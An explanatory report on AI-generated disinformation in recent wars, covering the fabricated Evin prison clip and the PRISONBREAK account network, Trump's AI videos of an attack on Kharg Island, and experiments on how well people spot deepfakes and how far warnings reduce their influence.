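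In June, ISW described the flag videos as part of the Kremlin's systematic campaign. By September it had concluded that some military bloggers and army units were making them on their own initiative, although the Defence Ministry and the state news agency TASS also circulated suspect footage. Some units may have been trying to convince their generals that they had met their deadlines. In July, after a regiment's AI footage of a village in the Kharkiv region became public, a Russian Telegram channel reported that the general in charge had dismissed the regiment's commander and one of its battalion commanders.

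## How did a fake clip of a real air strike get into the news?

On 23 June 2025, the day before the Twelve-Day War ended, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many of its political prisoners. Before the strikes were over, social media accounts were sharing a six-second, black-and-white clip of the prison gate exploding that looked like security camera footage. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posted it, and The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it in their coverage. The strike did destroy the gate, but somebody had almost certainly fabricated the clip from an old photograph.

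### The first two hours

The times below are in Tehran time and come from two investigations. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025) dated the strikes using satellite images, heat data, witnesses and the first videos online. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), published by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied the accounts on X that spread the clip.

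- 11:17: the strikes began.
- 11:52: an X account called @kavehhhame posted about an explosion at Evin. It was one of more than 50 false accounts that Fittarelli and colleagues later identified as a single network.
- 12:05: another account in the network, @KarNiloufar, posted the clip of the gate.
- 12:06: somebody outside the network posted what seemed to be footage of the aftermath, the earliest that the researchers could find on X.
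- 12:09: an account that openly used AI, and that the researchers suspect of working with the network, posted a different synthetic clip, of the prison burning. Accounts in the network also began claiming to have heard the explosions.
- 12:18: the strikes ended.
- 12:36: the network began urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. Its posts assured them that the area was safe.
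- 1:21: Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, confirmed the attack on X.

The time of Sa'ar's post is less certain. Citizen Lab puts it an hour after the network's, which would be shortly after one o'clock. Amnesty International's *Iran* puts it minutes after Katz's announcement, which would be nearer half past one. Sa'ar wrote that Israel had warned Iran to stop targeting civilians, and ended in Spanish with "Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!").

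The network's calls to march on the prison drew almost no response online, apart from one post with 46,000 views, and did not bring out a crowd. That was fortunate, because the next day Iran's police announced that a bomb squad had disposed of two unexploded missiles on the prison grounds.

### Why newsrooms used it

An editor who checked the clip would have found that much of it matched other evidence. Israel had announced the attack, and genuine videos showed smoke over the prison. The gate in the clip looked like the one on Google Street View. Taouk and Hair (2025), who check videos for the Australian broadcaster ABC, noted that the clip showed the explosion in the right place, so checking the location would have made it seem more credible.

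The security-camera look helped too, because it made the poor quality seem normal. DW pointed out that it also made the clip harder to trace, because reverse image searches work less well once the colour is removed.

Journalists had little to compare the clip with, and Iran's internet blackout had only partly lifted. The earliest verified video of the wrecked main entrance that Human Rights Watch gives a time for went online at 3:01 p.m., almost three hours after the clip. The verified videos it describes show smoke, rubble and damage, so only the fake seemed to show the blast itself.

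Sa'ar's post probably mattered most. He belonged to the government that had ordered the strike, and Taouk and Hair report that major outlets used the clip after he shared it. Reporters may have found it plausible that an Israeli minister had film from a camera outside a prison in Tehran, because Israel had already shown pictures from inside Iran. On the first day of the war, the media received blurred photographs of agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in Iran with missile systems. The founder of the Mossad's influence branch has since told the newspaper Israel Hayom that his staff distributed them (Ilnai 2026, *Secret Mossad branch revealed*).

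There is no public evidence that Sa'ar knew the clip was fake. Citizen Lab noted, however, that he never retracted it.

The New York Times told readers that a clip in its report "appears to have been digitally manipulated" and that it had removed references to it. The BBC and ARD also deleted the footage and added notes. Sky News had reported it too, according to Alimardani and Gregory of Witness. The corrections were small because the stories were otherwise accurate. Israel had bombed Evin, so the mistake was easy to forgive and perhaps easy to overlook.

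BBC Persian also identified the clip as fabricated. Within days, the network used the clip in a fake BBC Persian news bulletin.

### The evidence against the clip

The strongest evidence that the clip was fake is a photograph of the prison gate that Voice of America's Persian service published in May 2023. DW found what was presumably the original in an X post from that January. It matches the clip's first frame, down to the missing tiles on the left of the entrance and the bare shrubs in the lower right corner. Israel bombed the prison in June, when the shrubs should have been in leaf. Other summer pictures of the gate and photographs taken after the strike show dense foliage. Alimardani and Gregory trace the picture to an article from 2021, but both dates are before the strike.

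The clip also has visible oddities. When the gate explodes, just before the two-second mark, the straight lines of a door wobble in a way that solid objects don't. The label "CAMERA 07" in the corner is in English rather than Persian, Iran's main language, but this is a weak clue because an imported camera might well use English.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Taouk and Hair that the clip's quality was "too poor for proper analysis using forensics or our models", but he thought it "more likely" that somebody had used AI to turn the photograph into video. DW and a rapid-response panel of experts run by Witness also concluded that the clip was probably AI-generated. Amnesty's analysts found that somebody had manipulated it digitally, probably starting from an old photograph of the gate. A few months later, Fittarelli and colleagues called it AI-generated without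 qualification.

The experts were more certain that the clip was fake than about how someone made it. The match with the photograph makes it very unlikely that the clip was recorded in June 2025. But an artist with effects software could have added an explosion to the same photograph, and the clip's poor quality makes the two methods difficult to tell apart.

Without that photograph, the Evin clip might have remained in dispute, as a similar clip from the same war has. On 15 June, Iranian state media circulated what looked like a recording of a security-camera screen, showing an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in north Tehran. It showed wrecked cars, burst water pipes and a ruined six-storey block of flats. Other evidence confirmed the strike and the deaths and injuries it caused. Some of the detectors used by the Witness panel found signs of AI, and the panel's experts noticed physical inconsistencies.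 But BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive sign of a fake, and Alimardani and Gregory treat the case as unresolved.

### The network called PRISONBREAK

Darren Linvill of Clemson University and his team first noticed 37 suspicious accounts on X that had interacted with the clip. They worked with Citizen Lab to expand the list to 53 and named the network PRISONBREAK.

The evidence that one team ran the accounts is strong. The accounts were created in 2023 but published almost nothing before January 2025. About half were registered with the same obscure email domain. They posted during normal working hours in the Middle East, and at least three-quarters of their posts came from X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone. Many had stock photographs or hidden faces as profile pictures. Fittarelli and colleagues have high confidence that the network was coordinated and inauthentic.

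Its posts urged Iranians to overthrow their government. On 13 June, as the first Israeli strikes landed, it shared at least nine posts with images of apparent unrest and burning military vehicles. Two days later it posted videos, at least two of which showed signs of AI, of people queuing at cash machines and starting to riot. From 20 June it promoted a nightly protest in which people shouted "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies, partly by reusing other people's videos and adding sound. It also tagged BBC Persian and other broadcasters in its posts, apparently hoping they would use its material.

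Most of the network's posts had small audiences, but the Evin clip became famous through a minister and several newsrooms rather than the network's own followers.

#### Was Israel behind it?

Fittarelli and colleagues argue that the timing shows the network knew about the strikes in advance. The network posted the clip 13 minutes before the strikes ended. Within an hour of the last strike, it had also posted a professionally edited video that combined AI images with apparently real footage of guards abusing prisoners. The researchers think it highly unlikely that anyone could have prepared all this so quickly without knowing Israel's plans.

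The argument is weaker for the clip alone. The clip appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and a person with an old photograph and a video generator can make six seconds of footage in a few minutes. It correctly shows the prison gate being destroyed, but the gate is the part that outsiders can photograph, so a forger who knew only that Evin was under attack would probably have chosen it anyway. The researchers accept that a professional group could conceivably have worked this fast without warning, though they consider it less likely.

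It is also unclear whether the network made the clip. Farid's company, GetReal, traced the earliest copy to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society". Amnesty found that it had first appeared on Persian-language Telegram channels, but could not trace its source. Neither gives a time for the Telegram posts. If the clip was on Telegram before 12:05, the network may have copied it, which would weaken the case that whoever made it ran PRISONBREAK. The maker would also have had even less time, which would strengthen the case that they knew of the attack in advance.

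The case for Israeli involvement therefore rests more on the whole pattern of activity than on any one clip. The researchers compared three explanations against ten pieces of evidence.

| Who ran the network | Likelihood, according to Citizen Lab | How the ten pieces of evidence fit |
|---|---|---|
| The Israeli government, directly or through a contractor | High | All ten fit |
| The US government | Medium-high | Three fit, six are neutral, one doesn't fit |
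| Another government | Low | Three fit, two are neutral, five don't fit |

The second row makes a weaker case against an American role than the researchers' written explanation does. In the explanation, they call three facts inconsistent with American responsibility: Sa'ar's post, the network's links to a pro-Israel account, and its Middle Eastern working hours. In the table, they mark all three as neutral. The only item they mark against American responsibility is the network's resemblance to other campaigns that investigators have attributed to Israel.

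Sa'ar's post is also poor evidence of who made the clip, because a minister might share a viral video that makes his government's attack look good no matter who made it.

The researchers say they "cannot conclusively attribute" the network, and that X withholds the account data that might let them do so. They sent X their list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when they published in October. The Israeli embassy in Washington didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* (2025).

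The Israeli news outlets Haaretz and TheMarker published a parallel investigation, which L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* (2025) summarized. They reported that a private contractor with Israeli government support had recruited native Persian speakers and created false accounts that promoted Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. This supports Citizen Lab's preferred explanation, but the journalists drew on Citizen Lab's research, so the two investigations are not fully independent.

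Ilnai's article about the Mossad reports that the agency's influence branch ran a "poison machine" of fictitious social media accounts aimed at Iran's government, and had created online influencers with AI. Most of this concerns preparations for the 2026 war. The article also reports that toppling the Iranian government was not yet a Mossad objective in June 2025, when PRISONBREAK was already calling for an uprising. It doesn't mention PRISONBREAK or the Evin clip. Its account of an Israeli agency doing this kind of work makes Citizen Lab's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

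### What happened behind the gate

The clip shows a gate blowing apart. Human Rights Watch identified eight apparent impact sites across the prison, although it could not confirm that a bomb had hit every one. The strikes came during visiting hours and damaged buildings hundreds of metres apart, including the clinic, the central kitchen, the visiting hall and areas that held political prisoners.

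Iran's judiciary said that 80 people had died, and sources told Human Rights Watch that the true number was probably higher. The dead included prisoners, their relatives, prison staff and people who lived nearby. Five were social workers, one of whom had her five-year-old son with her. Thirteen were young men doing compulsory national service. Leila Jafarzadeh had come to post bail for her husband. Two political prisoners described seeing the clinic on fire and said that inmates had pulled 15 to 20 bodies from the rubble. The strikes also destroyed a building next to the main gate where families brought clothes and medicine for prisoners.

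Katz described Evin as an agency of government repression. Later that day, Israel's military called it a symbol of oppression and alleged, without giving details, that Iran had conducted intelligence operations there. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of a military target and called the attack an apparent war crime. Amnesty International said it should be investigated as one. Both organisations sent questions to Israeli authorities and had received no answer when they published.

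Alimardani and Gregory argue that the clip concealed the harm by making the attack look like a clean, precise strike. For many Iranians, they write, the broken gate symbolized hope for the prisoners behind it. But the bombs killed some of those prisoners, and advocates reported that survivors had been moved to worse conditions. Iranian state media were using fakes to exaggerate the damage to Israel, whereas this fake made the damage in Iran look smaller.

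The paper also argues that such images gave Iranians a false sense of security, because state news was playing down the bombing at the same time. Its main example is a man in the Sattar Khan district of Tehran, who told the researchers during the war that Israel "has nothing to do with us". Days earlier, Israeli strikes had killed Parnia Abbasi, a 23-year-old poet, and her family in the same neighbourhood. He later sent the researchers pictures of smoke over Evin and no longer knew what to believe.

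Alimardani and Rigot (2026) wrote in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that after decades of official lies, some Iranians assumed in June 2025 that their government was exaggerating or inventing the civilian deaths, until they saw the consequences for themselves. That distrust was much older than the Evin clip, and the man in Sattar Khan gave his reassurance before anyone had posted the clip. Nobody has measured how many Iranians saw it or whether it changed their idea of the danger.

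## What happened when Trump posted an AI video of an attack on Iran?

Unlike the fake Evin clip, which illustrated a real air strike, the videos Donald Trump posted on 30 August 2026 showed an attack that never happened. US forces had bombed the island in the videos twice that year, and for several hours officials did not say whether it was under attack again.

### Sunday night and Monday

On Sunday 30 August, US forces hit two rocket launchers on Larak, a small Iranian island in the Strait of Hormuz. A US official said Revolutionary Guards there were preparing to fire rockets carrying sea mines into the strait. Hafezi and Lawder cite an Iranian news agency's report that the strike killed three people. Iran fired missiles at two US air bases in Jordan, and its army said it had also sent drones against a base in the United Arab Emirates.

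Hours after the two countries had traded attacks, Trump posted a video on Truth Social with the words "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!! President DJT". Kharg is about 660 kilometres west of Larak. Raw Story's *Impeachment calls as Trump froths at AI video of Kharg Island* (2026) describes an airman in the video looking out of an aircraft window while an oil terminal bursts into flames. A second video showed missiles hitting a coastal oilfield. Moments later, Trump posted a clip of himself playing golf.

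Reuters asked the White House and the Defense Department about the post outside office hours and got no immediate answer. Iranian media had not yet reacted. Stewart and Lawder wrote that detection software had found the video most likely synthetic. Lead Stories' *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (2026) got the same result from three other detectors and pointed out how calm the airman was. Oman Observer's markets report *Oil climbs as attacks resume in Iran War* (2026) repeated Trump's words and added that the military had not confirmed them.

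On Monday, Hamid Bovard, Iran's deputy oil minister and the head of its national oil company, called Trump's posts "laughable". According to bne IntelliNews' *Iran says Kharg oil hub remains operational after Trump AI video* (2026), he said that work on Kharg Island had not stopped "even for a moment" and that contractors were repairing storage tanks. A US official also said that day that there had been no attack on the island. *Trump Shares AI Video* (Walker, 2026) presents this as the Defense Department correcting the president but doesn't name the official.

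Vice President JD Vance then told reporters that the post was a message to Iran and that Trump "likes to switch it up" online. In the remarks the Associated Press quoted, Vance didn't say what the message was. The same day, Trump told Fox News, "We're going to hit them hard," and told reporters in the Oval Office that the renewed strikes did not mean a return to full-scale war. Reuters' account of those remarks doesn't include any comment from him about the videos.

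### Why readers couldn't tell a threat from a report

Trump's caption on the August post was in the present tense, like a news flash, and the post included no condition, demand or date. A threat usually refers to a future action and gives the other side a way to avoid it. Trump made that kind of threat in March, when he said he would order strikes on Kharg Island's oil installations unless Iran stopped attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz (Erickson, Hafezi and colleagues, 2026, *Trump threatens to strike Iran's Kharg Island oil network*). North Korea's animated attack on Washington also came with a condition.

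Kharg was a plausible target. It covers only about eight square miles, but supertankers can dock there, unlike along much of Iran's shallow mainland coast. About 90 per cent of Iran's crude exports passed through it before the war. Council on Foreign Relations' *Kharg Island* also lists the times Trump threatened the island and then backed down. On 11 June he wrote that the United States would hit Iran "VERY HARD" that night and would take Kharg at some point soon, then called off the strikes in a later post. IBTimes UK's *Trump Posts AI Images of Iranian Ships and Aircraft Being Destroyed* counts at least five deadlines he set and abandoned in the month to 21 April. Someone who knew this history could have taken the August post for another bluff or for the attack he had kept promising.

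Trump had earlier used the same account to announce a real attack on Kharg. On 13 March he wrote on Truth Social that US forces had "totally obliterated every MILITARY target" on the island. Hours later he released real footage of the bombing, as ANI's *"Iran totally defeated," says Trump* (2026) reported. US forces struck Kharg again in early April, and the island's governor later said that 548 missiles had hit it in all. In August, a few hours after real US strikes elsewhere in Iran, Trump used the same account to post an AI video of the island exploding, without labelling it as AI.

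Recognizing that the video was fake didn't settle whether Kharg was under attack. Nick Sortor, a right-wing activist, called it "AI slop" and added, "So I have no idea what to do with this information." He saw no reason to believe that Kharg was under fire, but his confusion was reasonable. People had used synthetic footage to illustrate real strikes on Evin prison and the US base in Qatar, so a fake video of Kharg didn't rule out a real attack there. Detectors could show that the footage was synthetic, but not whether an attack had happened. To find that out, people needed a witness, a satellite image or an official willing to answer.

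News outlets interpreted the post differently. The Ukrainian outlet hromadske treated it as a claim that Iran's Kharg Island had been destroyed and noted that Trump had offered no proof (*Trump claims Iran's Kharg Island 'blown to pieces,' posts AI-generated video*). NDTV cited unnamed experts who thought he might be trying to intimidate Iran (*Trump's New 'AI' Attack On Kharg After US Bombs Iran's Larak Island*).

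Walker also raised the possibility that Trump might have believed the video. This would be surprising, since Trump could ask his generals whether it was real, but he had needed to check with them before. In March, after fake footage showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, Trump said he had confirmed with a general that nothing had hit the ship. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026) quotes him calling this his "first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it".

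### The other AI war images

Trump's feed was full of AI images and videos well before the war. *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025) called his White House the first to use such imagery in everyday communication. Many of the examples were crude satire, such as a video of Trump piloting a jet and dumping faeces on protesters. In January 2026, AP (2026) reported alarm over a different kind of picture, a realistic edited image of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest. The homeland security secretary's account had posted the original image.

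On 15 March, two weeks into the war with Iran, Trump accused Iran of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" and told reporters, "AI can be very dangerous, we have to be very careful with it." He also accused Western news outlets, without evidence, of coordinating with Iran to spread its fakes (Cai, 2026). In a post quoted by The New Region, he wrote that the only battles Iran won were those "that they create through AI". Four days later his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the fakes were "meant to make it look like something's happening when the exact opposite is", according to PolitiFact.

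The complaint was partly justified, since Iranian outlets had published fake pictures of burning cities and wrecked American equipment. But Hegseth's description also fits the Kharg videos, which showed flames at an oil terminal that was in fact operating normally.

In May, with the ceasefire close to collapse, Trump posted still images of American forces destroying Iranian targets. One Saturday he published 16 posts in 90 minutes, nine of them with AI imagery, including exploding drones and a sunken Iranian navy, according to The Daily Beast (2026). Another image showed burning boats under the caption "Bye Bye, Fast Boats". A third showed a US warship firing a laser at an Iranian aircraft, with the words "Lasers: Bing, Bing, GONE!!!" The official White House account shared the images on X, where they reached 2.1 million views. A Pentagon technology official posted a matching message, according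 to IBTimes UK's *'Bing. Bing. Gone.' Trump Shares AI Laser Attack Images on Iran*.

The laser picture exaggerated what the US Navy could do. The Congressional Research Service had found that shipboard lasers can generally engage only one target at a time, and Admiral Daryl Caudle, a senior naval commander, said the Navy should be "embarrassed" not to have a dependable laser yet. Iran's commanders presumably knew about these limits, so the picture was a weak threat. The Kharg videos were more alarming because American aircraft clearly could carry out the attacks shown.

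Trump also posted genuine clips of American strikes, as he did in July. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly defended those posts to Axios, saying he would "never apologize for honoring the incredible talent of our warfighters". That defence is hard to apply to the Kharg videos, because no American had carried out the attack they showed.

The practice continued after August. At 8:58 p.m. on 15 November, Trump posted a video of rows of troops praying on the tarmac beside two military transport planes. Neal (2026), in *Trump Posts Bizarre Troop Video After Shocking Revelation*, noted that less than an hour earlier the television programme "60 Minutes" had reported that Iran had hit at least 31 American military and diplomatic structures in eight countries, and that the Pentagon had not disclosed much of the damage.

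The video of praying soldiers that Trump posted appears to be a seven-month-old clip that its creator had labelled as AI-generated. In *FAKE Video Shows Deploying U.S. Soldiers Kneeling In Prayer On A Runway*, an April fact-check for Lead Stories, Thompson (2026) reported that the creator uploaded the clip to TikTok on 5 April with an AI label. Two days later, an X account reposted it as "a moment most people never see", with a request to "say AMEN". Trump's post included a screenshot with almost the same request. *Trump's AI-Generated Video of Praying Troops Called 'Absolutely Sickening'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) noted that he had left out the AI disclosure, and that sailors on one aircraft carrier were reportedly preparing for a longer deployment.

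The prayer video contains no violence, and any harm it did was different from that of a false report of bombing. But like some of the Iranian fakes, it lost its maker's label as other people reposted it.

### Looking for consequences

Traders would react to the loss of Kharg within minutes, so any effect of the video should appear in oil prices. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, had closed the previous week at $88.10 a barrel. By 02:41 GMT on Monday it stood at $90.61, and Reuters' *Oil jumps more than 2% after US attack on Iran's Larak island* (2026) attributed the rise to the Larak strike. It was at $91.25 by 09:03 GMT, according to AsiaOne's *Oil rises over 3% as US, Iran resumes military attacks* (2026). It peaked at $91.52 and closed at $90.49, up 2.7 per cent on the day, according to McCartney's *Oil settles up by more than 2.5%* (2026).

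The analysts in these reports attributed the rise to the real fighting, and none blamed the video. One at Saxo Bank added that a public holiday in Britain had thinned trading and sharpened the movement. The timing supports them, because a rise based on a false report should have reversed once Iran denied it, but Brent was still up $2.39 at the close, after Bovard and Vance had both spoken. The post may have added to the early rise, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of the missiles.

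Actual attacks on Iran's oil trade moved prices much further. S&P Global's *Platts Dated Brent rallies to $114.26/b as US-Iran war heats up* (2026) reports that a related benchmark for physical cargoes rose from $89.64 a barrel on 28 August to $114.26 on 9 September. US forces struck five Iranian tankers in the last days of that period.

The coverage mentions no military alert set off by the post. Iran's army said its drone attack on the base in the Emirates early on Monday was retaliation for the casualties on Larak, though the timing makes it look like a possible reaction to the post. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, promised that day to "respond decisively" to any aggression, but Reuters could not tell whether he spoke before or after Trump's post. Iran's foreign ministry appealed to the United Nations over the strike on Larak.

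The reports also don't quote any allied government or member of Congress responding to the videos. Raw Story's headline mentions calls for impeachment, but the only person the article quotes making one is a British volunteer who supports Ukraine. The other critics in the article are commentators and activists.

An entry in a database of AI incidents hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, comes to a similar conclusion. *AI-Generated Video of False Military Attack on Iran's Kharg Island* classes the post as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly have led to harm, and mentions no reports that it did. Software wrote the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

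The danger was still real because Iran had said that it would answer a strike on its major oil and gas facilities with devastating attacks on its Gulf neighbours. A false report about Kharg was therefore among the most dangerous to publish. Iran's government could check it by contacting the island, but the neighbours, who could expect missiles if the report was true, had no such quick check. The risk would have been greater if fighting had cut communications with Kharg, or if an Iranian commander had acted on what he saw on his phone. Neither seems to have happened on 30 August.

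### A taunt or a false report

The videos can be read as a taunt. The airman's calm is absurd, Trump had been posting AI fantasies about Iran for months, and he moved straight on to golf. He had little to gain from a lie that Iran could disprove by morning. Vance's account and Bovard's ridicule also fit this reading. On this reading, reporters who asked whether Kharg was burning were taking mockery too literally.

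But those clues were useful mainly to people who could watch the video closely and already knew Trump's habits. Others came across his words in a headline or a market report, without seeing the airman or the golf. Trump was commander-in-chief in a war that had resumed that evening, and he posted on the same channel he had used to announce the March raid. He falsely stated that an attack was under way. Government offices could have corrected this at once but left the public waiting for hours.

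Trump probably meant to taunt or frighten Iran, but whatever his intentions, he also gave the public a false report of a military attack. He could have avoided this by adding "soon" or "AI" to the caption.

Within a week, Kharg was in the news again because of real attacks. On 5 September US forces struck three Iranian tankers, one of them near the island, according to The Irish Times' *US strikes three Iranian oil tankers after Tehran attacks naval ships* (2026). Three days later AP's *US military says it has destroyed 5 Iranian oil tankers* (2026) cited Iranian reports of explosions on Kharg itself. Anyone who remembered the August videos had a reason to hesitate before believing the news, though there is no evidence that people dismissed it because of them. This time US Central Command issued a statement that named the five tankers and gave the location of the one near Kharg.

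## What do such videos do to the people who see them?

No published study seems to have measured how the Paris film, the Iranian fakes or the Kharg videos affected the people who watched them. Researchers have instead tested people on related material, such as AI clips of everyday scenes, staged confessions and information about civilian deaths. These experiments give fairly good evidence on whether people recognize AI video and whether warnings work, but much less on whether scenes of an attack change anyone's views on war.

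### Can people recognize AI video?

People can tell AI-generated video from real video somewhat better than chance. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 973 American adults to judge 18 silent clips each, nine real and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The clips showed ordinary scenes to do with health, the environment or entertainment. Participants judged 62.5 per cent of them correctly and mistook real clips for AI about as often as they mistook AI clips for real.

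As a group, the participants had a good idea of their limits. Before the test they expected to get 62 per cent right. They overrated themselves mainly in comparison with other people, ranking themselves almost 13 places out of 100 too high on average. Those who were much surer of their answers than their results justified were also more willing to share the clips with family or friends. This correlation doesn't prove that overconfidence makes people share clips, but it suggests that the people who pass them on are not the best judges of them.

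In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) found a similar overall accuracy, 60 per cent, among 87 viewers with no professional experience of AI, computer graphics or video production. The viewers identified 79 per cent of the AI clips animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those Veo 3 made from a written description. The researchers used a different model and only six clips for each technique, so the gap may reflect the models more than the techniques. Viewers also mistook about half of the real footage of natural scenery for AI.

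Only Liang and colleagues tested scenes of crisis. Their 20 reviewers could answer "real", "generated" or "uncertain", but rarely chose "uncertain". They called the generated clips real about a third of the time. They judged an average of about 2,400 generated clips each, which gave them an unusual amount of practice.

The researchers found that 633 of 16,038 generated clips, about 4 per cent, fooled all five reviewers who judged them. But a propagandist can make many clips and post only the best. Someone who makes 25 versions of an explosion may get one that hardly anyone would doubt.

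All three studies asked people to look for fakes, which people rarely do when scrolling through a feed. The participants also watched without sound, captions or comments. A caption can make a fake more believable by linking it to a real attack, and a comment can expose it. The results could therefore be too high or too low for everyday viewing.

There is some evidence from outside the laboratory that people act on such images. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a single fake still picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread in May 2023. Thousands of people shared it, some panicked, and futures on the Dow Jones share index dropped briefly before officials confirmed that nothing had happened. The day was otherwise quiet, so the cause of the dip is easier to identify than after the Kharg post, when real missiles were also moving the price of oil.

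### Do scenes of attack change fear or support for war?

Governments presumably care most about whether such videos change viewers' fear or their support for military aid or retaliation, but the evidence on this is the weakest. No published experiment seems to have shown people a realistic synthetic attack and then measured any of these effects. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of deepfake research, notes an abundance of literature speculating about the harms deepfakes could do.

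The closest experiments concern real casualties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement* describes a national survey and four experiments by Alon Kraitzman and colleagues. In the survey, Americans for whom civilian deaths in Ukraine were more salient were also more likely to see the war as a defence of democracy.

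IMI, a Ukrainian media organisation, reports figures from an experiment in this research that gave 800 participants different amounts of information about civilian casualties. Of those who saw details, 78 per cent scored high on an empathy index, compared with 51 per cent of the control group. Among high scorers, 82 per cent supported continued US military aid to Ukraine, against 59 per cent in the comparison group.

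The difference in empathy is good evidence that the information had an effect, because the researchers decided who received it. The difference in support for aid is weaker evidence, because researchers cannot assign people to feel empathy, and people who already favoured Ukraine may have been more inclined to feel it.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to a film like the one about Paris. The casualty experiments gave participants facts about other people's suffering. The Paris film also relied on viewers' fear for themselves, which can lead people to support opposing policies. A frightened Parisian might want NATO to stop Russia in Ukraine, or France to stay out of the war. The Indonesian version used the same explosions to argue against sanctions on Russia.

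Sympathy for Ukraine may also have been easier to win than support for risking a wider war. Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, in *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*, ran survey experiments with 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Respondents in all five countries strongly endorsed Ukraine's sovereignty. If viewers already thought Ukraine was in the right, a film could gain little by arguing the point, and their agreement did not commit them to accepting the risk of a wider war.

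*Video killed the news article?* reports that studies comparing moving with static media disagree about which has more influence on political learning and memory, so it isn't clear that a realistic video moves people more than a written appeal. The effects may also be small. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarizes an argument that a single piece of false news persuades few people because it competes with everything else they read and hear.

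A video can do some damage even if nobody believes it is real. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in two countries with deepfakes of politicians making bizarre statements. Participants found the videos far less believable than genuine articles, yet the politicians' reputations suffered. Opinions of individuals may shift more easily than opinions about war, but the result makes it plausible that a threat or a boast could work on viewers who know the video is fake.

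### Does knowing that a clip is fake cancel its influence?

The best evidence comes from videos of people confessing. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which some participants read a warning before the video that it was a deepfake.

In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, the video seemed to show a local official, secretly filmed in a bar, admitting that he had taken a bribe. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The control group averaged −0.40, close to "impossible to say". The group that watched the deepfake after a warning averaged 0.87.

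Disbelief in the warning doesn't account for the result. Of the 75 people who received the warning, 52 said afterwards that the video was fake. Their average rating of the official's guilt was also 0.87, and 28 of them cited the video's contents as a reason for thinking him guilty.

The second experiment, with 275 participants, added a real version of the confession, played by an actor, and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table shows the share of each group who judged the official guilty because of the video, which was 10.4 per cent in the control group.

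| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| "Deepfake videos exist" | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% |

A specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so one person's answer moves these figures by two or three points. In the third experiment, 223 British participants watched a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. About half saw an AI-generated version, and the rest saw a real video of an actor. Among those who saw the AI version, the warning reduced the share who believed the confession from 87.5 to 56 per cent. That experiment had no control group, so it can't show how many would have believed the accusation without any video.

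Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation. The official and the influencer were fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about them beyond the video. Some may have treated the video as part of the story, as moviegoers judge a character guilty although they know the film is fiction.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this question. In the first experiment, 1,250 British participants read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a local politician of being the driver, while a control group saw no video. A warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt considerably, but warned participants still thought the politician guiltier than the control group did. The researchers also tried to make the witness less credible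 by giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one, but participants found her more convincing, and the warning worked no better.

#### Labels on pictures of war

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested labels on images from the war between the United States and Iran. It used still images and had only 15 people who made posts and 15 who viewed them. The viewers browsed a mock social media feed of nine posts: three with fully AI-generated images, three with real images altered with AI, and three with original photographs. On the AI posts, viewers could open a record of what AI had done to the picture, based on the creator's own account or on a detector's verdict.

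Viewers accepted these disclosures but didn't trust the pictures. For a post that its creator had labelled as a hypothetical air strike, they rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.40 out of 5 and their trust in the picture at 2.47. All 15 found an original photograph more credible than a fully generated image. Labelling seems to have worked in the study, since low trust is the right response to an invented air strike, but the researchers had asked the viewers to open the records, which few people would do while scrolling. They also didn't ask whether the picture of the air strike had frightened anyone or changed their view of the war.

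In the study, only five of the 15 viewers recognized an AI-generated satellite image as synthetic before using the feed. Iranian media used that kind of fake to claim that an American radar had been destroyed. Nine of the 15 people making posts also got their disclosures wrong, attaching a "source" image to a picture of a radar site although the researchers had supplied no original for it.

LeeYouk also reviews larger experiments with labels. In one, by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels on AI images made people less likely to believe false claims that the images illustrated. But the labels also made them more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Iran really did attack the US base in Qatar, for example, and a label on the Sora clip of the explosions might have led some viewers to doubt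 the attack. A miscaptioned video of an old missile barrage might look more trustworthy because it would carry no AI label.

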